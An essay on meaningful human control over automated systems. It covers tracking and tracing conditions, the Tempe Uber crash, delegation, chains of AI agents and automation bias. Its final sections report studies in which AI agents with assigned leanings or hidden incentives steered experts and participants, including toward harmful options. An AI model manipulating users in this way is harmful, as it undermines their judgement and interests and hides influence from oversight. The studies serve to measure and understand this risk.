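*Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (Miracchi, 2021) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36's work on weapons in 2013. Earlier documents had mentioned human control, but *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) credits Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate.

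Article 36 argued from two premises: hardly anybody accepts a machine applying force with no human control, and someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of the situation, doesn't substantively control the weapon. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude this second kind of case.

Many governments and scholars liked the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that lawmakers and engineers couldn't tell which rules or designs followed from the phrase, and proposed an account that a lot of later work builds on. They also argued against confining the idea to weapons, since car accidents, medical care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

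Their conditions don't mention any particular technology, which made them easy to apply elsewhere. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists surgical robots, diagnostic algorithms, smart homes and automated cars among the applications so far. Public officials face a version of the "fire" button problem when they act on a score they can't check. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp examine one such case, in which the Dutch tax agency used an algorithm to classify risk.

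### Responsibility without machines

The account starts from a 1998 theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds that a person is morally responsible for an ordinary action only if they have "guidance control" over it, which has two parts.

First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a good range of circumstances, the person would act differently if there were a strong reason to. The person must both recognise reasons and act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that she should go out and help a person lying in the street, but still be unable to leave the house.

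Second, the process must be the person's own. She has to see, on the basis of evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. A brainwashed person might respond to reasons very well, but through a process that somebody else implanted. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin toss her own method, so she is responsible for the result.

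Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. On their view, responsibility depends on how the whole process behind an action works. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore needn't end human responsibility for it, as it might if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this view by treating an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and they adapt the two parts of guidance control to processes that include machines.

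### The tracking condition

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan watches Federer win a match point and concludes that Federer is this year's champion, but rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the fan's belief is true, and the fan had good evidence for it. But the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so he doesn't know that Federer won.

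The same test applies to a machine. Let P be the claim that there are children near a military target. The machine tracks P if both of these hold:

- If there were children near the target, the machine would indicate that there were.
- If there were no children there, the machine would not indicate that there were.

A good record isn't enough to establish tracking. One image classifier was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but it did so by checking for snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also depends on who is using the machine. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

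The machine's behaviour must vary with people's reasons as well as with the facts. If a commander wants to spare children, the machine should stop the attack when children are present, and if her reasons changed, its behaviour should change too. The machine doesn't need moral understanding to do this. It doesn't have to be infallible either, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

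A machine can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and they consider her culpable. So control is at most one of the things a good system needs.

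### The tracing condition

The tracing condition requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Philosophers already use "tracing" for cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does often lies with people other than its user. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and didn't, he is responsible if the system later prevents him from doing it. But he can't inspect everything himself and relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, so one of them may be responsible for a crash. The designers also have a duty to make his check possible.

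The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Because nobody has both the understanding and the responsibility, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that there is a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant to misuse it.

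This makes it hard to satisfy the condition just by requiring it. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, how well it resists hacking, how well its operators are trained, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. She may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires her to.

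Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A person can control a machine from far away and long in advance if she has confined it to situations where it does what she wants. Someone in the loop may also control very little, like a shopper who approves a television from a shortlist the retailer chose.

### A fatal crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary,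 had been looking at her phone.

The relevant human reasons, whether those of the law, the company, the operator or Herzberg herself, all favoured stopping for a person in the road, so nobody needs to settle whose reasons take priority. But the software would not reliably identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. The car therefore failed the tracking condition, because it didn't respond to those reasons by braking in time.

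Tracing is harder to assess. Some of Uber's engineers could presumably have known how the software treated jaywalkers, but they may have thought the operator would deal with whatever it missed. The operator was supposed to intervene, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Whether she understood the car well enough depends on how much understanding the condition demands. She surely knew that a test car can make mistakes, and if that is enough, the outcome traces back to her. If she also had to know which mistakes it was likely to make, the outcome may trace to nobody. Kozlovski points out that the framework is deliberately vague about this so that it can fit different settings. He adds that designating the safety driver as responsible wouldn't be enough to satisfy the condition, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a workable way to act.

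Suppose that before the crash, a manager at the company knew the software couldn't handle jaywalkers, approved the night tests anyway and accepted that she would answer for the results. Tracing would hold, because she knew about the problem and had accepted responsibility. But tracking would still fail, because the car didn't do what her reasons required. Unlike the commander who wants her unlawful attack, the manager didn't want anyone hit.

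A car might recognise pedestrians anywhere and brake for them, yet still kill someone who steps out from behind a van, too close for any car to stop. Tracking holds, since the car responded correctly to the facts and to everyone's reasons. But the carmaker may have bought the software and assumed that the supplier had tested it, while the supplier assumed that the carmaker would. Tracing then fails, because nobody knows what the car can do or thinks it is their job to know. Better tracing wouldn't have saved this pedestrian, but it could save others, because people who understand a system and feel responsible for it are more likely to fix it before it kills somebody.

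The "system" in this account includes the road and the driver as well as the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians might still be under control on a road that keeps pedestrians away from it. They also want evidence about whether drivers can do what the design requires of them. Researchers have found that drivers need about 8 to 15 seconds to regain awareness of a traffic situation after a prompt to take over. Even an alarm when the Uber car first detected Herzberg would have given a distracted operator less time than that.

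### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have, and that designers can work towards:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and stays within it. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car may drive, such as dry roads and daylight. Here they must also specify which morally significant situations it may enter. Uber could have kept its cars off roads where people often jaywalk until the software could recognise them.
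2. The people and the machine have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation. A designer has to find out what operators believe the machine can do, and correct them where they are wrong. Showing the operator what the car has detected, and how unsure the classification is, would help with this.
3. Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. The designer has to ask whether the person who will get the blame can really intervene. A driver may have a brake pedal but too little time, while a clerk may have plenty of time but no permission to overrule the computer.
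4. There are explicit links between what the machine does and what people do who are aware of their moral responsibility. This calls for records of who set each limit and who approved each release, and for making sure that those people knew at the time what they were taking on.

These properties are more useful to an engineer than the two conditions. Applying them before the Tempe crash would have raised the right questions. But words like "appropriate" and "compatible" still leave a lot to judgment. The first property also assumes that designers can foresee the morally difficult situations, but a machine on an open road will meet some they didn't list.

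### Reasons against the machine's answer

When software recommends and a person decides, meaningful human control depends on whether the person can tell that a recommendation is wrong. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imaginary hiring manager who rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of his company's software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert doesn't know this, and its accreditation gives him good reason to trust it.

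Herbert signed the rejection, but he lacks three kinds of responsibility for the discrimination. He isn't *accountable*, in the sense of deserving blame, because he couldn't have known what he was doing. He isn't *answerable*, because he can't explain why April scored badly. The discrimination also isn't *attributable* to him, because it doesn't express anything he values. His company can truthfully report that a human made the decision, even though nobody at the company may be responsible for what was wrong with it.

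Having the software explain its recommendations may not be enough, because an explanation mainly gives Herbert reasons to accept the recommendation, and a plausible case for rejecting April might only make him more confident. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think that users also need what philosophers call defeaters, which are reasons to stop relying on a belief. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is false, such as excellent references from April's last two employers. An undercutting defeater is a reason not to trust the software in this case, though it doesn't show that the output is false. Herbert would have one if he learned that the software tends to underrate Black women.

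Access to such reasons is useless without the authority to act on them. If Herbert had to get three signatures to overrule the software and none to follow it, he would probably follow it. To be able to contest a machine's output, an operator needs information that counts against it, enough time to consider that information, and permission to depart from the output without a penalty.

The architect Eyal Weizman dealt with an official who apparently lacked the first of these. In 2020 the United States revoked his permission to travel there without a visa, because an algorithm had identified him as a security risk. The official he spoke to had no information with which to doubt the alert, and asked him for fifteen years of travel history to help work out what had triggered it.

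Contestability has limits, though. The software can give Herbert defeaters only for weaknesses that somebody has already discovered. Huq also cites evidence that probation officers made predictions worse by overriding a risk score. The officers may have been acting on hunches, and a warning about a specific fault is better than a hunch, so this isn't a reason to withhold defeaters. But it suggests that companies should check whether their operators' overrides improve decisions.

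### One phrase, several meanings

Some philosophers think people treat the meaning of "meaningful human control" as obvious, even though each of the three words can be taken in several ways. "Meaningful" usually describes the control, but it could describe the human. On that reading, a healthy adult with no medical training would not be a suitable person to supervise software that reads X-rays. The word could even refer to what is meaningful in life, and then the phrase would mean that people should keep control over what counts as good or beautiful.

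The "human" in "meaningful human control" may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person the system affects. Cyclists, for example, often gain some control over their own safety by looking a driver in the eye to check that the driver has seen them. They lose that control when software is driving, however much control the passenger has. "Control" may cover a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs or where people may use it. A dermatologist who knows that a program for detecting skin cancer was trained almost entirely on pale skin gains some control without changing the program, because she can give its results less weight for a patient with dark skin.

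A more pointed criticism of the tracking condition is that a machine could respond to human moral reasons with no person involved in any particular decision. "Human control" would then describe how the machine behaves, not who is in charge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking is only one of their conditions, and that tracing always requires an actual person. That reply defends their full account, but not a company that advertises human control because its system "follows human values".

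The phrase can still be useful despite its many meanings. The broad account of a "system" covers designers, operators, lawmakers and road layouts, so it can include most of these meanings. But almost any safety measure then counts as a contribution to control. Anyone who claims that a machine is under meaningful human control should therefore have to say which people control which parts of it, and how.

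### Whose reasons count

Everyone's reasons agreed in Tempe, but people's reasons often conflict. A passenger may want to get home in time for a football match, while the law requires the car to keep to the speed limit and other drivers expect it to follow local habits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the relevant reasons depend on the case. They think an automated car should obey the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar idea of those conventions. They accept that two people could agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given car satisfies it.

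Kozlovski examines three proposals for narrowing the choice. Under one, a machine should respond only to good reasons, not to whatever motivates its user. A car would then refuse to help its owner run over a neighbour's flower bed, which seems right. But it would also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino with his child's college fund. Many people would think the trip is a terrible idea and still not want cars to veto destinations.

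A moral operational design domain handles these two cases better. The designers could forbid the car from driving on lawns except in an emergency, and from considering why its passenger wants to go somewhere. This works because people have made the moral choice in advance, but the approach gives no guidance on how they should make it.

The remaining proposal, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, ranks reasons by how close they are to the action. Wanting to take the wheel now is a proximal reason, and wanting to travel safely is a more distal one. The car acts on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy asks to drive and the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes back control.

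The result is sensible, but the rule depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. If the car drives more safely than Lucy does, her wish to drive conflicts slightly with safety from the start, so under the rule the car should never have let her drive. To avoid this, the designers would have to decide how much added risk to accept so that she can drive, which is the kind of question the ranking was meant to settle.

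None of the proposals gives people outside the system much say. Tracking requires a machine to respond to the reasons of some people who design, regulate or use it. Herzberg did none of these things, so her interest in crossing the road safely could affect the car only if a lawmaker or an engineer had taken it into account.

### When the reasons don't settle it

Even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count, those reasons might not favour one option. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but most people who were torn would still be torn.

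Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that it is common. It is a problem for tracking because a machine that weighs reasons needs numerical weights, and there may be no correct ones to give it. His example is an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. Engineers could assign weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and compute an answer, but those weights would be falsely precise.

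Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose a hospital's software recommends giving an organ to one of two patients, and the reasons don't favour either of them overall. If the software reports that it chose that patient because she is younger, it gives a reason in her favour but doesn't explain why her age outweighed everything in favour of the other patient. The doctor hasn't seen that trade-off, so she can't properly answer for it.

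Designers could have the software make no recommendation in such cases, though if these cases are as common as Kozlovski believes, it would often give no advice. They could instead choose one precise interpretation of a vague standard and apply it. Or a person could commit to one of the options, which, according to the philosopher Ruth Chang, gives that person a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski leaves open whether any of these replies would work within the framework.

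A simpler reply is that tracking only requires a machine not to act *against* the balance of reasons, so either patient would be an acceptable choice. That seems right for a single case but is less convincing over many. If the software handles 200 such ties a year and picks the younger patient every time, the hospital has a policy of preferring the young, and perhaps nobody chose it. Underdetermination therefore threatens control over a pattern of decisions more than control over a single one. To control the pattern, somebody would have to look for it and approve it.

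### Measuring control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Testers can, in principle, verify the factual half of tracking. They can put a pedestrian in the road, remove her, or move her out of the crosswalk, and check whether the car's behaviour changes as it should.

But ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a car passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 perfect stops, it might still miss one pedestrian in a hundred. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a million would take about three million tests without a miss. The calculation also holds only for situations like those in the tests, so no number of photographs of wolves in snow would have revealed the husky problem.

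No neutral test exists for the moral part of tracking, because testers must first decide which reasons the machine should respond to. They can measure whether a car gives cyclists a metre and a half of space, but how much space cyclists deserve is a moral judgement.

Some of tracing's requirements are easier to measure than others. A company can test whether its operators understand a machine by asking them to predict what it will do in 20 situations. It is harder to establish whether they appreciate their responsibility. The definition requires only that somebody be "in the position to understand" that others may blame them, but elsewhere Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a weapon may be out of control if its commanders don't actually feel that its actions are theirs. An auditor could check the weaker requirement by reading job descriptions and training records. The stronger one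 concerns what people think and feel at work, which may change as they get used to a machine that is nearly always right.

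## How keeping a decision relates to controlling a machine

Whether people may hand a decision to a machine and how much control they need over that machine are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. Even if a machine met every condition for meaningful human control, letting it make the decision might still be wrong.

### Four ways to run a dam

Suppose a river authority runs a dam above a town. After heavy rain, somebody has to decide whether to open the gates. Opening them floods some farms, but waiting too long risks a much bigger flood in the town. The authority has software that forecasts the water level and could use it in four ways.

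| | With control | Without control |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer decides | She checks the forecast against the river gauges and has two hours to choose | She has two minutes, sees only the word "open", and needs her director's permission to refuse |
| The software decides | It opens the gates within limits that the authority set and tested, and an engineer who understands it answers for the results | It opens the gates under settings that nobody has looked at for years |

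In the top row, the authority has kept the decision. A law requiring a human to decide would allow both arrangements, although the hurried engineer contributes little to the decision beyond putting her name on it.

TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* describes the death of Jeremy Banner, which may be a real case of a decision kept in name only. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a machine, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Banner had switched on his Tesla's autopilot ten seconds before a truck turned onto the road ahead, and the car went under its trailer at full speed. A driver can't really keep a decision he has no time to make, even though Tesla may say that the driver is always responsible. The case isn't clear-cut, because Banner had been steering ten seconds earlier and should still have had a fair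 idea of the traffic.

In the bottom row, the authority has delegated the decision, perhaps because a flash flood can arrive before the staff do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar arrangement for pilots, who defer by default to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but can overrule it, for example when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding his own system. People may have more control over software they have tested and confined than the hurried engineer has over her own decision.

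An authority can also lose control without making a new decision. For example, it might set up the software carefully, but then the responsible engineer retires and a campsite opens on land that the software's map shows as empty fields. Delegating the decision was reasonable at first, and might be reasonable again if somebody updated the map.

People can keep a decision without having meaningful control over it, and they can also retain control over a decision they delegate. Even when they retain control, the delegation may still be wrong. Suppose a court handed sentencing to a program that responded exactly to the legislature's reasons, and a senior judge understood the program and answered for every sentence. The tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control would be met. But if Susienka is right, a defendant would still have a complaint, because nobody bore the moral weight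 of her sentence.

The parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons have endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the consensus goes no further, and even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

### Which question comes first

In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins argues that every attempt to achieve meaningful human control has fallen short because people skipped the first step, deciding what machines should do. He says it is worth working out how to control a machine only once it has an appropriate kind of output. He thinks evaluative outputs are never appropriate, so on his view no amount of control would make it right to have a machine decide who is suspicious.

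The best argument for this order is that people can't control a machine unless they can tell when it has gone wrong. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) separates outputs that people can verify from those they can't. A biopsy can show whether a program was right to classify a mole as cancerous, but no such test exists when a hiring program calls an applicant a "good candidate". Even if she does well in the job, somebody the company rejected might have done better.

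Having the program explain itself wouldn't solve this. The usual methods apply a second model to an opaque one to estimate which features mattered most for a particular output. Robbins compares the result to a translation from a language nobody can read. It may be accurate, but nobody can check it. He also cites a study in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning found such explanations confusing and classified cases no better with them than without. He argues that if using an opaque program was wrong to begin with, adding another opaque process can't make it right.

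This argument is persuasive about explanations but probably too pessimistic about testing. A company could let the program choose a random half of its new staff, let managers choose the rest, and compare the two groups after two years. It would first have to decide what counts as doing well, and hiring committees disagree about that. But it could then check the program's choices against the agreed standard, at least on average.

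Robbins would then have to concede that whether a decision is suitable for a machine sometimes depends on what checks people can arrange. This is true of his example, since people can verify a skin cancer diagnosis only if somebody does a biopsy.

He related the two questions differently in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), where limits on delegation are part of meaningful human control. One of its necessary conditions is that people don't delegate outputs that require explanations, and he treats outsourcing moral decisions as a loss of control. The difference affects what people can conclude from a claim that a system is under control. On the thesis's view, the claim implies that the machine is doing a job suitable for a machine, whereas on his later view somebody has to establish that separately. The later view seems safer, because under it a company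 can't defend what its machine does just by showing how closely it supervises the machine.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports the opposite view, that control can make it acceptable to delegate a decision. In the debate over weapons, the philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep control without such a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can keep control from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough for future weapons.

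The argument is strongest where people want to keep a decision because of a problem that control can fix. If the river authority worries only that the software will ignore the farmers and that nobody will answer for its mistakes, it can deal with both by setting limits, testing them and putting a competent engineer in charge. It is then hard to see what would be wrong with letting the software open the gates.

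Defenders of this view must concede that control doesn't answer every objection. It doesn't stop a commander from using a weapon unlawfully or help when the objection is about who decides. For example, someone who wanted a friend to put thought into choosing a present won't care how well the friend supervised the software that chose it.

Whether people should consider delegation or control first therefore depends on the reason for keeping the decision. If the reason is about who decides, people can settle whether to delegate without knowing anything about control, and Robbins is right that work on control would be wasted. If the reason is that machines make mistakes or leave nobody responsible, people have to know what control is achievable before they can say whether to delegate.

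Autonomous weapons are an especially hard case because critics give both kinds of reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three objections:

- Near-future robots can't make the distinctions that the laws of war require.
- Nobody may be responsible for the deaths they cause.
- Letting a machine control life and death is wrong however advanced the machine is.

Better control could in principle answer the first two. It answers the third only for someone who accepts that a machine under human control doesn't itself control life and death. Somebody who objects to a machine choosing the victim probably won't accept that.

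### Delegating the decision to delegate

Under the decide-to-delegate rule, people keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over, but in practice they can delegate much of that choice too. Tomašev and colleagues describe AI agents whose task is to find and assign work to other agents, which amounts to "delegating the act of delegation itself".

Hospitals could do the same thing less obviously. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans, clears 9,000 and refers the 1,000 it classifies as doubtful to radiologists. The software then determines which decisions people make. If nine of the cleared scans show a cancer, the radiologists won't see them, because the software didn't classify them as doubtful.

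The radiologists could also check 300 of the cleared scans at random, but there is about a 74% chance that the sample would include none of the nine. The hospital would learn more from a bigger sample or from following up its patients. Either way, people have to arrange the check, because the software refers only the scans it rates as uncertain.

This kind of delegation seems acceptable as long as the hospital sets the threshold for referral and can change it. Managers use much the same terms when they let staff decide which problems to bring to them. If the software also decided whether the hospital could change the threshold, nobody at the hospital would hold the power that the rule protects. People can let a machine choose which cases to hand over and still comply with the rule, but only if they keep the power to end that arrangement.

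Porter, in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, argues that the people who decided to delegate are responsible for such harms, even if they later had no control over the system and didn't know what it was doing. In Porter's view, they deserve blame if they had no morally adequate purpose in delegating. This makes it easier to find a responsible person than under the tracing condition, which also requires someone to be able to understand the system. But the responsible person may be unable to explain what went wrong or prevent it from happening again.

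### Chains of agents

When AI agents pass work to other agents, the person who decided to delegate understands even less of what will follow. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to arrange his mother's move to a smaller flat for under $900. The assistant passes the job and the budget to a booking agent, which tries to save money by asking a third agent to fit everything into one van. The third agent has the movers throw out a trunk of old letters. No agent has disobeyed an instruction. The man knew that his mother treasured the letters, but he didn't think to mention it.

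Tomašev and colleagues explain this danger with the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a small misunderstanding because nothing in the request looks forbidden. If each handover preserved what the person wanted 95% of the time, and nobody corrected mistakes, five handovers would preserve it about 77% of the time and ten about 60%. Real chains may do better or worse, but agents that check only for forbidden requests won't catch this kind of error.

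An agent's authority should shrink with each step down the chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and that separate permissions determine which permissions it may grant. The man let his assistant spend money and hire movers, but he never gave it permission to dispose of his mother's belongings, and perhaps he had no right to. No agent further down the chain should have had that permission.

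Software can enforce such limits well when they concern a sum of money or access to a file, but this is harder when they depend on what an instruction means. For example, an agent told to fit everything into one van might take that as permission to throw out whatever doesn't fit.

Responsibility also weakens as a job is passed along, even if the contracts are clear. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, the assistant answers to the man for the whole job, the booking agent answers to the assistant, and the third agent answers to the booking agent. Each agent checks the next one's work and passes a signed report back up the chain. The assistant checks whether the booking agent has checked the packing, but doesn't inspect the packing itself.

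This gives the man one party to complain to and a record of what happened. But an AI assistant can't deserve blame, so some person or company has to be responsible for what it does. The record may also be accurate without being useful, such as a signed report that everything in the van arrived on time and under budget.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" to stop responsibility from disappearing along the chain. At these points an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. Asking is much better for anything irreversible, because the man could then decide while he could still save the letters, whereas accepting liability would only get him compensation, which wouldn't replace them.

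Even then, an agent has to recognise that it has reached such a point, and an agent that classifies the letters as waste paper won't stop to ask. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be able to recognise when a technically safe request is too ambiguous, then challenge it or ask a human. That would help, but it has the same weakness as the hospital's software, since the agent selects which uncertain cases reach a person.

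### What people can notice

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends human checks on machines even as the machines get more accurate. He argues that people sometimes have evidence that a machine's answer is wrong, and he does not appeal to dignity or responsibility.

Lange opposes the view that when a system is reliably better than its user, its answer should replace the user's own reasons. He worries that a machine's success will make it seem infallible, so that users assume it has already considered everything they know. There is still a good argument for the view, because someone who adjusts an accurate thermometer's reading according to how warm she feels will be wrong more often than someone who just reads it.

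He proposes that people should normally defer to a system with a proven record but withhold or reconsider that deference on any of four grounds. A dermatologist using a program that detects skin cancer could meet all of them:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system. The patient is a child, say, and the developers tested the program only on adults.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. Her colleagues have noticed that the program misreads pictures from one type of camera.
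- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- She has information that the program plausibly didn't consider. The patient tells her that the mole has doubled in size in a month.

These exceptions can let a less accurate judge improve on a more accurate one. Suppose the program classifies 95 of 100 moles correctly and the dermatologist classifies 85 correctly. If she overrules the program every time they disagree, the total is 85. But if she overrules it only in four cases where one of these exceptions applies, and is right in three of them, the total rises to 97.

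Lange concludes that one case for meaningful human control does not depend on moral or political values. He is right that somebody who cared only about accuracy would still want human checks, even on a weather forecast, where nobody's dignity is at stake.

But Lange also says that conflicts and errors of this kind require a human arbiter, and this doesn't follow. A second program could detect that the patient is a child or that the camera is unreliable, and Lange allows that the conflicting authority could be an AI. People also overrule machines for bad reasons, as the probation officers in Huq's article seem to have done. Lange's argument therefore supports checks by whoever or whatever is best at noticing errors, which will often be a person now but may not always be.

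It is also an argument for controlling a delegated decision rather than reserving it for people. Lange thinks the dermatologist should defer to the system if none of the four grounds applies. He adds that few current systems qualify for this deference, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to detect problems. Narrow medical imaging programs come closest to meeting these requirements.

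His fourth ground matters most in chains of agents, where the person with the relevant information may be several steps away from the agent that decides. The man would probably have been worse than any of the agents at loading a van, but only he knew about the letters.

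## How people lose decisions they meant to keep

Lange's dermatologist does better than her program only if she notices the few cases it gets wrong. Many organisations rely on someone in her position, and that person can gradually stop making the decision even though nobody chose to take it away. They still sign, and the decision is still theirs under the rules.

### Going along with the machine

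Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. When the assessment was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

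Experience helped in that experiment, but it isn't reliable protection. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. Six people is a very small group, but one would expect the most skilled readers to need the tool least and resist its influence best.

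The researchers could count errors because each of those scans had a correct answer, but many decisions that people want to keep have none. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper that article summarizes, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 professional analysts working with Claude Code.

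The analysts had to work out whether a fictional cooperative's advisory programme for farms had raised productivity, and then recommend what to do with the programme. They made four choices, including how to measure productivity and whether to estimate the effect for all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled. Each choice had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the analyst's agent would favour, and the analyst didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its side. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent also had to drop its position if the evidence contradicted it.

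A coin flip determined which of two options each analyst's agent favoured. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had had no influence. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it (86% versus 14%). Unless some analysts chose an option *because* the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless.

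Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for one. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

The agents had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices helped determine the figures the analysts based their recommendations on. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme from the agents' randomly chosen leanings alone. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

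Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half regarded the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the agents had about as much influence on the analysts who called the recommendation their own as on those who gave the agent most of the credit. Asking people is therefore a poor way to find out whether they made up their own minds.

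The 86% may not reflect how much people ordinarily defer to agents, for two reasons. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings to measure their effect, so the influence may be weaker in everyday work. And, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects, someone who follows a persuasive and methodologically sound argument hasn't necessarily given up her independence. She might have followed the same argument from a colleague.

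The objection is fair for any one analyst, but it matters less across a profession, because colleagues lean in different directions and their influence partly cancels out. But if thousands of analysts use the same model, they may all lean the same way on questions the evidence doesn't settle, without anyone having chosen that direction.

Going along with a machine can also make people wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. Those shown a deliberately wrong AI suggestion were far less likely to say they didn't know. They were about a third as accurate as people without AI and nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

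An AI agent might also be set up to serve an aim other than the user's. In a trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 participants rated four options before and after talking to an AI agent. One option suited the participant best, and the other three would harm them in some way. When the agent had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, participants' ratings shifted towards the harmful options and away from the best one. Agents that were also given established manipulation techniques had no greater effect, so banning those techniques may not remove the danger.

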